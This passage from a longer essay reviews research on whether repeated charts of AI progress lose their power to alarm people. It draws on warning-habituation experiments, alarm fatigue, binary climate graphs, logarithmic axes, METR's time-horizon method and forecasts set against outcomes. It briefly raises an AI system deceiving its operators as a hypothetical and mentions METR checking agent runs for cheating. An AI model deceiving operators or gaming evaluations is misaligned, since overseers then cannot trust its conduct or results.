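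On this account, an AI system that unexpectedly deceived its operators might alarm people more than another doubling of the time horizon, even if the doubling mattered more. People who know the trend learn little new about the technology from a point that falls where they expected. The same point could still have high signal value for someone just learning that the trend exists. Signal value might also fall as people come to use AI every day, even if they rarely see a chart.

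One objection to theories based on surprise is that people fear and act on many dangers they fully expect. Forecasters warned of Hurricane Irma days before it reached Florida, and *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* reports that about 6.8 million people said they evacuated.

However, the hurricane was less expected than this suggests. Irma formed on 30 August 2017 and reached the US mainland on 10 September, so the forecast was recent news. The storm's path was also uncertain. *Media Coverage, Forecasted Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms, and Psychological Responses* reports that the path shifted across Florida in the days before landfall, and that the whole state was under threat at one point. Much of the surprise may have come with the forecast. People could also protect themselves by leaving, while readers of a capability chart have no such obvious course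 of action.

The objection still defeats the strongest version of the claim, that only unexpected dangers alarm people. Patients often become more nervous as an operation approaches, even when they have known the date for months. An AI curve could similarly alarm people if they thought it was approaching a dangerous level. It would be less likely to do so if they thought the danger was decades away or would affect someone else.

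### Predictions that data could test

Comparator theories and Gershman's threshold model differ most clearly when people correctly predict a high point on the curve. Researchers could ask people to forecast the next time horizon, show them the result, and compare the reactions of those who forecast it accurately. Comparator theories predict that these people will react weakly whether the horizon is 2 hours or 200, while the threshold model predicts that they will react strongly to any horizon they consider dangerous.

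A disappointing result would be just as useful. If a reader thinks a result far above the trend and one far below it are equally unlikely, both have the same surprisal, so surprise should draw as much attention to a bad year for AI progress as to a very good one. But concern should fall after the bad year if it depends on how dangerous AI seems. A survey would need separate questions about attention and concern to detect this difference.

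Researchers could test whether people respond to ratios or amounts by showing a steadily doubling series to people who make straight-line forecasts. A constant reaction to each new point would suggest that they respond to ratios, and a growing reaction would suggest that they respond to amounts. Half the participants should see a logarithmic axis and half an ordinary one, because the choice of axis might itself affect their reactions.

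Recovery after a pause is hard to interpret. A person who sees no charts for a year and then reacts strongly to a new one may have recovered from habituation, or may be surprised by how far the curve has risen. Showing some people the old chart again would help separate the two explanations. Habituation theory predicts that even the old chart will regain some of its effect, while a theory based only on prediction error does not predict this if people remember the chart.

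Another disagreement concerns the setting in which people see a chart. Wagner later proposed that a stimulus has less effect when it is already active in short-term memory. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this can happen. A recent encounter leaves the stimulus active for a while, which causes a temporary decline in the response. Over a longer period, the animal also learns to associate the stimulus with a place, and the place alone can then bring it to mind. The response should therefore return in a new place. In the same theory, an unpleasant stimulus can make the place frightening, which strengthens the response and may hide the habituation.

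*Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior* notes that dual-process theory does not explicitly predict lasting habituation tied to one setting, and that comparator theories do not formally include the setting as a cause of recovery. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation is tied to its setting in at least some cases. If this applies to charts, someone who ignores a chart on social media might react to it at a town meeting. A fair test would keep the speaker and the explanation the same, because people may trust one source more than another.

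Researchers could also test whether gradual growth weakens a response more than repetition alone. *Habituation of the eyeblink response in humans* (Ponce, Quintana and colleagues, 2011) compared tones that gradually grew louder with tones of constant loudness. A version for charts could show one group a time horizon that climbs in steps from 1 hour to 16 hours, and another group a 16-hour horizon every time. Both groups would then see a 16-hour result and rate their concern. If the gradual group were less concerned, familiarity with the figure could not explain it, because the constant group would have seen that figure more often.

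## Experiments on repeated warnings and on charts of gradual change

Researchers do not seem to have shown people the same capability chart repeatedly and measured whether their concern fades. Some of the nearest experiments repeat a warning many times and show that people's response can weaken within days, but the warning is not a chart. Others compare ways of drawing a gradual trend, usually showing each person one graph, once. They show that a smooth curve can seem less serious than an abrupt change even when people first see it, before they have had time to habituate.

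### Security warnings in a brain scanner

Computer security is a convenient field for studying repeated warnings. A browser warns that a website may be unsafe, the person clicks past the warning, and usually nothing bad happens. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues at Brigham Young University studied how the brain responds to such warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

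In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots of programs such as Microsoft Word, six times each. They mixed in 20 more screenshots that appeared only once, to check that any decline in brain activity was not just tiredness. Of the 15 brain areas where repetition changed activity, 13 showed a steady decline over the six viewings. Activity rose in the other two, which belong to a network that is more active when the mind wanders.

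The warnings produced more activity than the ordinary screenshots in some brain areas, including one associated with arousal and the anticipation of bad events. But in those areas, the response to the warnings faded about as fast as the response to the screenshots. Studies of habituation usually find that strong stimuli keep their effect longer. A picture of a virus warning may be too weak a stimulus to show this, especially for someone lying in a scanner with no computer to protect.

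Those experiments each took place in a single session. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people over five days, each person at the same time every day. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day and rated how severe they were. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest could have an added symbol or a red background, or could jiggle or grow as they appeared.

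The researchers also counted how many times people's eyes came to rest on a spot in each image. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. People therefore looked less closely, but their eyes still rested on the image for about 2.1 of the 3 seconds it was on the screen, compared with 2.3 seconds on the first day.

People's attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) each time they saw a warning again, a drop of about 0.76 from the first viewing to the fourth. By the next morning they had regained about 0.37, or roughly half. Because the recovery was only partial, attention declined over the week. The recovery also seemed to weaken, as the brain scans showed significant recovery on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth.

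This agrees with what theories of habituation predict, but the conditions were far from ordinary life. The participants were all between 19 and 29, and they saw 260 images a day. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, concludes that people ignore warnings because of an automatic process in the brain, not carelessness. The scans are good evidence that such a process occurs, but they cannot show how much it affects what people do, since the participants' only decision was a severity rating.

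### A three-week test on phones

Vance and colleagues' second experiment did measure decisions. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to download, try and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. The students believed the store had no connection with the researchers. Before each download, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time, or sell their browsing data. Every student passed a quiz on these rules before starting.

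The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day. At the start, they rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end of the three weeks, the rejection rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

In the statistical model, each unchanging warning a student had already seen reduced the odds of rejecting the next forbidden app by about 2.7%. A student saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, enough to reduce the odds by roughly 85%. For the changing warnings, the reduction was about 1.2% each time. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app, although this estimate was much less certain.

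The decline was 32 percentage points in the group whose warning looked the same each time and 11 in the group whose warning changed. About two-thirds of the first group's decline therefore depended on the warning's unchanging appearance, which is hard to explain without habituation. Students may also have grown bored with the task, or decided the warnings were exaggerated because the apps were safe and installing a forbidden one caused no harm. But these explanations apply equally to both groups, so they don't account for the difference.

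At the end, the researchers asked the students to rate their concern about each permission from 1 to 7. The forbidden permissions averaged 6.0 and the harmless ones 2.0. Even students who had been installing many of the forbidden apps said, when asked directly, that such apps were worrying. The researchers hadn't asked this at the start, so the students' concern may have fallen from an even higher level. Still, a pollster who relied on that question would have found the students very worried and missed the change in their behaviour. Similarly, people who scroll past every chart of AI progress could still tell a pollster that it worries them.

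### Why appearance matters

Each update to a capability chart adds a new point, but the phone experiment suggests that this may protect the chart from habituation less than one might hope. Students whose warnings always had the same design responded less over time, even though the list of permissions changed from app to app.

Vance and colleagues also describe a 2013 online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and others showed people a dialogue box many times in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% of users recognised the change immediately. In a later study, showing the box more often cut the proportion who noticed to about a third. A new point at the end of a familiar curve could be just as easy to miss, at least for someone who glances at the chart between other posts.

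People can become less responsive to a warning before they have ever seen it. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, found in an online experiment that people who had become used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was larger when the notification and the warning looked and felt alike, and the researchers ruled out tiredness as the cause. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, adds supporting evidence from two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment. It argues that habituation to a notification can carry over to a warning even when people consciously know that the two differ.

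The experiments have not tested whether habituation carries over from one graph to another, as it does between pop-up boxes. If it does, people may react less than fully even to the first capability chart they see, because they have already seen rising lines in advertisements, company reports and news about house prices, and very few of those lines signal danger. A survey might then find that newcomers to the chart respond as weakly as people who have seen it fifty times, which would look like evidence against habituation.

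Some warnings keep working even when they are repeated very often. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) describes modern browser warnings as extremely effective, citing a study of more than 25 million warning displays. It attributes much of their improvement to design. In one study it cites, 79% of participants turned back when a warning covered the page and required a decision, compared with 13% when the warning appeared alongside other content. A capability chart resembles the less effective kind, because it appears among other content and readers can move on without making a decision.

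### Hospital alarms

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a set limit. Nurses hear so many of these alarms that hospitals worry about "alarm fatigue", in which staff respond slowly or not at all. If alarm fatigue is common, then repetition can weaken the response even of trained people who know that a life may depend on it.

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) is the most useful review for this question because Paine, Goel and colleagues looked for measured behaviour. The review covered 32 studies. Depending on the hospital and ward, from less than 1% to 36% of alarms needed any attention or treatment. The rest were either false, such as those from a loose sensor, or accurate but unimportant.

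Only two of the studies tested whether nurses who heard more alarms responded more slowly. On one adult ward, nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to reach the patients whose monitors sounded most often and 45.4 seconds to reach those whose monitors sounded least, but the study found no link between response time and the number of false alarms. In a children's hospital, nurses responded more slowly as the number of unimportant alarms they had heard in the previous two hours increased.

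A delay of 12 seconds may have causes other than habituation. When many alarms sound, a nurse may already be at another bedside. A nurse who has checked the same patient six times that morning and found nothing wrong also has good reason to finish another task first. Neither study randomly assigned nurses to hear more or fewer alarms, so we cannot tell these explanations apart from their results.

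Later reviews have not found much stronger evidence. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Sixteen used questionnaires, and only two used laboratory experiments. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles. In one of them, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led people to silence or ignore alarms. The review also describes patients who died after staff had switched off or missed an alarm. Such reports make the problem credible, but a nurse's own explanation of a missed alarm is weak evidence of why it was missed.

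### False alarms and tornadoes

People may also stop responding to warnings because earlier ones were false, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. This differs from habituation because a person who has heard ten false alarms may reasonably believe that the eleventh indicates less danger.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes them a large natural test of habituation. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than otherwise expected. The obvious explanation is that people in those areas had learned to ignore warnings, although the casualty figures don't show who took shelter.

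Surveys do not clearly support that explanation. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. But respondents reported their own behavior, and may have made it sound better than it was.

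The comparison with AI depends on what people take a capability chart to predict. A chart that shows a real increase in ability is not a false alarm. But a commentator who posts it with a warning of imminent disaster is making a prediction, and if several such predictions fail, readers may come to distrust both the commentator and the chart. That distrust would lower their concern, and redesigning the chart would do little to raise it again.

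### The frozen-lake experiments

A gradual change may look unimportant even the first time someone sees it on a chart, so repetition may not be the only problem with a steady chart. The best evidence for this comes from *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025), which compared two ways of showing the same warming trend.

The idea came from a lake in Princeton, New Jersey, where residents used to skate every winter. Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton University, interviewed them and searched old newspapers for records of the ice. According to Grist, an environmental news site, residents had noticed that they could skate less often but had not necessarily connected this with climate change. Liu wondered whether the loss of skating might make climate change more vivid than rising temperatures do.

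In the main experiment, the researchers told participants about an invented town called Townsville, which had cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. They randomly assigned each person to see one of two graphs covering about 80 years. One graph showed the average winter temperature each year, and the other showed only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers generated the two sets of data to be equally correlated with time, as they explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town.

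SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the fullest account of the results.

| Measure | Temperature graph | Lake graph |
|---|---|---|
| Average rated impact, invented town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Average rated impact, real towns | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Participants who saw a clear break in the data | 56% | 73% |

The abstract reports results for 799 participants, and the difference between the groups had a Cohen's *d* of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Cohen's *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. A value of 0.40 means that a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The effect is clear but moderate, and many people who saw the temperature graph still thought the impact was large.

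The lake group also thought that the town's temperature had risen more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. Grist reports that the effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the points on the temperature graph, which suggests that people who saw that graph had not simply failed to find a trend among scattered points.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 235 people and real records from five lakeside towns in North America and Europe, and found a slightly larger gap. According to *How to break through climate apathy* (Hewitt, 2025), a press release from the University of California, Los Angeles, people who saw the lake records also learned that activities such as skating and ice fishing had declined. Some of the gap may therefore reflect sadness about lost traditions. The experiment shows that the result also holds for real data, but it is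 a less clean test of the graph's format than the Townsville experiment, which used invented data.

### Why people see a sudden break

Liu and colleagues think that binary data create an "illusion" of a sudden shift. Suppose a town's winters average −4°C in 1940 and warm steadily to 0°C by 2020, with a typical variation of 1.5°C from year to year. If the lake freezes whenever the winter average is below −2°C, its chance of freezing falls smoothly from 91% in 1940 to 50% in 1980 and 9% in 2020. But a chart of whether the lake froze each winter shows a long run of freezes, a mixed period and then a long run without freezes, which viewers can easily see as one climate replacing another.

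To test the explanation, the researchers showed each of about 400 new participants one of the two Townsville graphs and asked whether they noticed a point where the pattern clearly changed. As the table shows, more people saw a break in the lake data. They also agreed more closely on the year of the break. In both groups, people who saw a break rated the impact of climate change higher than people who did not.

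This supports the explanation, but the explanation is probably incomplete. The proportion of people who saw a break differed by only 17 percentage points, so seeing a break would have to add more than 5 points to a person's rating on a scale from 1 to 10 to account for the 0.9-point difference in average ratings. More likely, the breaks in the lake data also looked larger, or something else contributed. The researchers mention emotional connection and reduced mental effort as possible causes. A skater can easily see why it matters whether a lake freezes, while a reader has to work out what two extra degrees would do.

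The ratings also measure only one part of alarm value, because participants judged how much climate change had affected a town, not how worried they were or what they wanted done. Liu and colleagues say future work should investigate whether such charts lead people to act.

### Whether binary charts inform or exaggerate

It is reasonable to ask whether a chart that works by creating an illusion misleads people. Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people," because both graphs show the same trend. The paper's abstract also states that the method does not select convenient data. Dubey goes further in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, arguing that the chart captures a real threshold when a lake that used to freeze no longer does.

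The argument is convincing for a lake. Ice either supports a skater or it doesn't, and people cared about the difference long before anyone charted it. The temperature graph leaves this out, so a reader who sees only that graph may underestimate what warming has done to the town. The binary chart corrects that mistake, but it causes another if readers conclude that the climate itself changed abruptly in a particular year.

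Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale University, told Grist that binary charts could convey urgency but tend to lose some of the data's complexity. The loss matters most when the threshold is arbitrary. For example, a chart showing whether any AI system could complete a 10-hour task half the time in each month would switch from "no" to "yes" and suggest a sudden breakthrough. A 5-hour threshold would make the switch earlier and a 20-hour threshold would make it later, although the underlying progress would be the same. An advocate could choose the threshold that gave the most dramatic date.

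A binary AI chart would be fairer if it used a threshold with consequences of its own, such as whether an AI system could carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help. Even then it would have a serious weakness as an early warning, because it would show "no" every month until the danger arrived, while an ordinary capability chart would show the danger approaching. Showing the two together would give readers both the trend and a reason to care about it.

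### How people misjudge exponential growth

The temperature graph in the lake experiments rose slowly and roughly in a straight line. AI time horizons have grown much faster, by repeated doubling, and people are poor at predicting how such a curve will continue.

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give estimates below 10% of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported that extra data points did not improve people's forecasts either. A regular reader of capability charts might therefore keep underestimating the next result.

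*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found the same bias during a real emergency, the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Americans tended to think that cases were growing in a straight line. Participants told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the growth and supported social distancing more. The instruction worked although explanations had failed in 1975, perhaps because they were judging a spreading disease that they already followed in the news.

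Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that people made smaller errors when they read how long cases took to double than when they read a percentage growth rate. METR's trend is usually described by its doubling time, so readers may understand it slightly better than they would a percentage.

Exponential growth bias can keep a chart of steady growth surprising, but it also makes people underestimate how far the curve will rise, so they may worry too little. The experiments measure this underestimate well but do not show whether repeated surprises make people more concerned or just get them used to being wrong.

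### What a logarithmic axis does

On an ordinary (linear) axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the gap between 1 and 2 hours is as large as the gap between 15 and 16. A logarithmic axis shows equal ratios as equal distances, so every doubling, such as from 1 to 2 hours or from 8 to 16, covers the same distance.

This turns exponential growth into a straight line. If a time horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

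*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives:

log₂ *h* = log₂ *h*₀ + *t*/*d*

The right-hand side grows by the same amount, 1/*d*, every month. For horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. On a linear chart 16 cm tall that starts at zero, the last doubling takes up 8 cm, half the height. On a logarithmic chart of the same height that runs from 1 to 16 hours, it takes up 4 cm, like every doubling before it. The same growth therefore looks explosive on the linear chart and steady on the logarithmic one.

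A logarithmic axis makes it easier to see whether progress has sped up, so an expert with that question will usually prefer it. A constant doubling time appears as a straight line, which bends upward if the doubling time shortens. On a linear axis, the curve gets steeper in both cases. A logarithmic axis also makes the early points visible, whereas on a linear axis they lie almost flat along the bottom.

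For other readers, a logarithmic axis can make growth seem less dangerous. In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2020) showed people the same COVID-19 data on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Those who saw the logarithmic axis predicted the growth in cases less accurately and thought the disease less dangerous. They also expressed less support for government measures and less intention to protect themselves. Teaching people about the two kinds of axis reduced these differences but did not remove them.

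Other experiments are less consistent. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, also found that people understood logarithmic graphs less well, and that the choice of axis changed how worried they were and which policies they preferred. But Sevi, Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, found that it had no effect on Canadians' support for confinement. A graph may have given people little reason to change their minds if they had already decided what they thought about lockdowns.

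The evidence that logarithmic axes impair ordinary readers' understanding is therefore stronger than the evidence that they change what people want governments to do. Opinions about AI policy may be less settled than opinions about lockdowns were in 2020, and if so, the choice of axis could affect them more. If a logarithmic capability chart leaves the public calm, researchers should test a linear one before attributing the calm to habituation.

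### Applying the results to capability charts

The warning experiments ran for days or weeks, and participants saw at least several warnings a day. Most people see capability charts far less often. A response that recovers by half overnight might recover almost completely between updates a month apart. But widely spaced repetitions can also produce longer-lasting habituation, so a month between updates does not guarantee a full recovery. No experiment on warnings or graphs has used gaps of months.

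People also see security warnings while trying to do something else, such as install an app. Obeying the warning takes time, which gives them a motive to dismiss it. A capability chart takes almost no time to read and contains no instruction to obey. The decline in the phone experiment, from 87% to 55%, is therefore not an estimate of how far concern about AI would fall after 71 charts.

Research on warnings about AI has only begun to address repetition. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that warned users of ChatGPT or Claude about risks as they chatted. The paper recommends limiting redundant warnings and says longer trials are needed to show whether people keep paying attention once the tool is no longer new. The extension's warnings are about a user's own conversation, which is a much more immediate matter than the progress of AI as a whole.

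The lake experiments have the opposite gap, because each participant saw the graph only once. Dubey suggested to Grist that seeing compelling graphics more often could stop climate change from fading out of people's minds. The warning experiments give some reason to doubt this if the graphic is always the same. People might even get used to a binary chart faster than to a temperature graph, because once the lake has stopped freezing, every update adds another identical mark, while the temperature can still reach a new record. Showing different losses in turn, such as an unfrozen lake one month and a cancelled football match the next, would be closer to the changing phone warnings that held students' attention.

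## Whether AI progress has been smooth and expected

A chart could lose its effect through repetition, as warnings did in the experiments, or because people can guess the next point. Comparator theories predict the second effect, but they apply to capability charts only if people expected the trend, and most forecasters did not. METR's time horizons rose fairly steadily until 2026, when the tasks became too easy to measure the best models, but AI progressed faster than most forecasts implied. Some abilities also appeared very suddenly, which the steady average does not show.

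### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, because 4 is twice 2 and half of 8.) For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates of how long the task would take. The professionals know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the software might need much less time.

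An AI model then attempts each task several times, using software that gives it tools. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and its staff review suspicious runs for cheating.

Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The formula can be written as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* (beta) that best fit the model's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

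METR measures the uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times on random selections of the same tasks and attempts. The results vary a lot. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR first reported a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### How steady the trend has been

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR later enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The last column below converts METR's doubling times into yearly growth.

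| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The periods overlap, so even the seven-month figure includes some of the recent faster growth. On a logarithmic axis the points still lie close to a line, but the line has become steeper. A reader who correctly learned the seven-month doubling time from the chart and applied it to a one-hour horizon would expect 3.6 hours a year later, while the faster rate gives 17 hours, nearly five times as long.

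The difference matters more over longer periods. METR's original trend pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. On the enlarged task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. Five more doublings would exceed 167 hours and, at 89 days each, would take until early 2027.

Some of the acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which means tenfold growth in a year instead of 17-fold. The new tasks lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised the GPT-5 estimate by 55%, which made the trend steeper. However, both sets show faster growth since 2024, so the acceleration does not depend on the change of tasks.

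By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. None of its tasks would take a human more than 30 hours, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model passes almost everything, a few tasks largely determine its time horizon, the task length at which its estimated success rate is 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks that are public online. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the gap reflects only how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

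A model can even get a shorter time horizon by passing more tasks. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including some it had actually failed. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply at the hard end.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide uncertainty interval. This was the limit of what METR's task set could measure reliably. Until the November update added longer tasks, the best-known capability chart could not show whether the time horizons of the most capable models were growing faster or more slowly than before. METR still says that progress is rapid but harder to measure. The evidence for a steady trend is therefore much better for the years up to early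 2026 than for the months since.

### How readers misread the chart

One of the main researchers on the time-horizon paper, writing for METR, complains that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A reader alarmed or relieved by the newest point on the chart may be reacting to noise.

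An expert's surprise can depend partly on an arbitrary choice about which tasks to include, as Cotra's did. Cotra's January guess of 24 hours by the end of the year looked too low after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If METR had used only its private tasks, the estimate would have been about 7 hours and much less startling. Cotra was probably right to revise the forecast anyway, since Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by May.

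Other readers treat the horizon as a measure of how much human work AI can take over. METR's figures come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. A doubled horizon also does not double the share of work AI can do. Someone who reads "eight hours" as "a full day of my job" will expect a dramatic change at work. If none comes, they may dismiss the next chart without ever having come to expect the curve or grown tired of it.

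### How forecasts compared with outcomes

Forecasts are the most direct evidence of what people expected. In Todd's comparison, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Someone who assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

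Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and estimated that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely difficult mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for the error. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster growth would last, so Todd often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The same difference between amounts and ratios separates the straight-line reader from the doubling reader. Todd forecast more accurately after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, which suggests that people who check their forecasts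 against results can learn to expect the curve.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a surprisal of almost 4 bits.

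The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was settled in November 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that only days earlier the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when this would happen was 2035. A month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. The Metaculus figure probably exaggerates the surprise, because many forecasters rarely update their numbers, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. People paying attention that week would have given a somewhat earlier date, though Mowshowitz thinks it would still have been nowhere near 2026.

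| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
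| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis settled (Metaculus) | 2035 | November 2026 |

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. People who follow news about jobs more closely than news about benchmarks may therefore have had few surprises so far.

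### People who did expect it

Some groups forecast the trend well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom heard about it through an AI newsletter or posts on X. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of machine-learning research was also nearly exact. They guessed too low on a cybersecurity test (a forecast of 62% against a result of 82%) and too high on a programming test (88% against 80.9%).

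These respondents had no secret information. Some extended existing trends, and those who explained why they had underestimated the cybersecurity test had often failed to extend the trend. This supports the idea that regular readers of capability charts can learn what to expect. Their forecasts were much less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected the revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share.

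A few forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. However, the scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely path, and their median forecasts were slower.

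In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* described a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. By July 2026, the institute judged that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on its own test. The comparison is uncertain because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them, as *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains.

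Silver's forecast was far too slow, but the result did not surprise people who had extended the line on the graph. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) says these people had long predicted that AI would overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027. If expectation weakens a chart's effect, it should do so first among people like them.

### Sudden steps within a steady average

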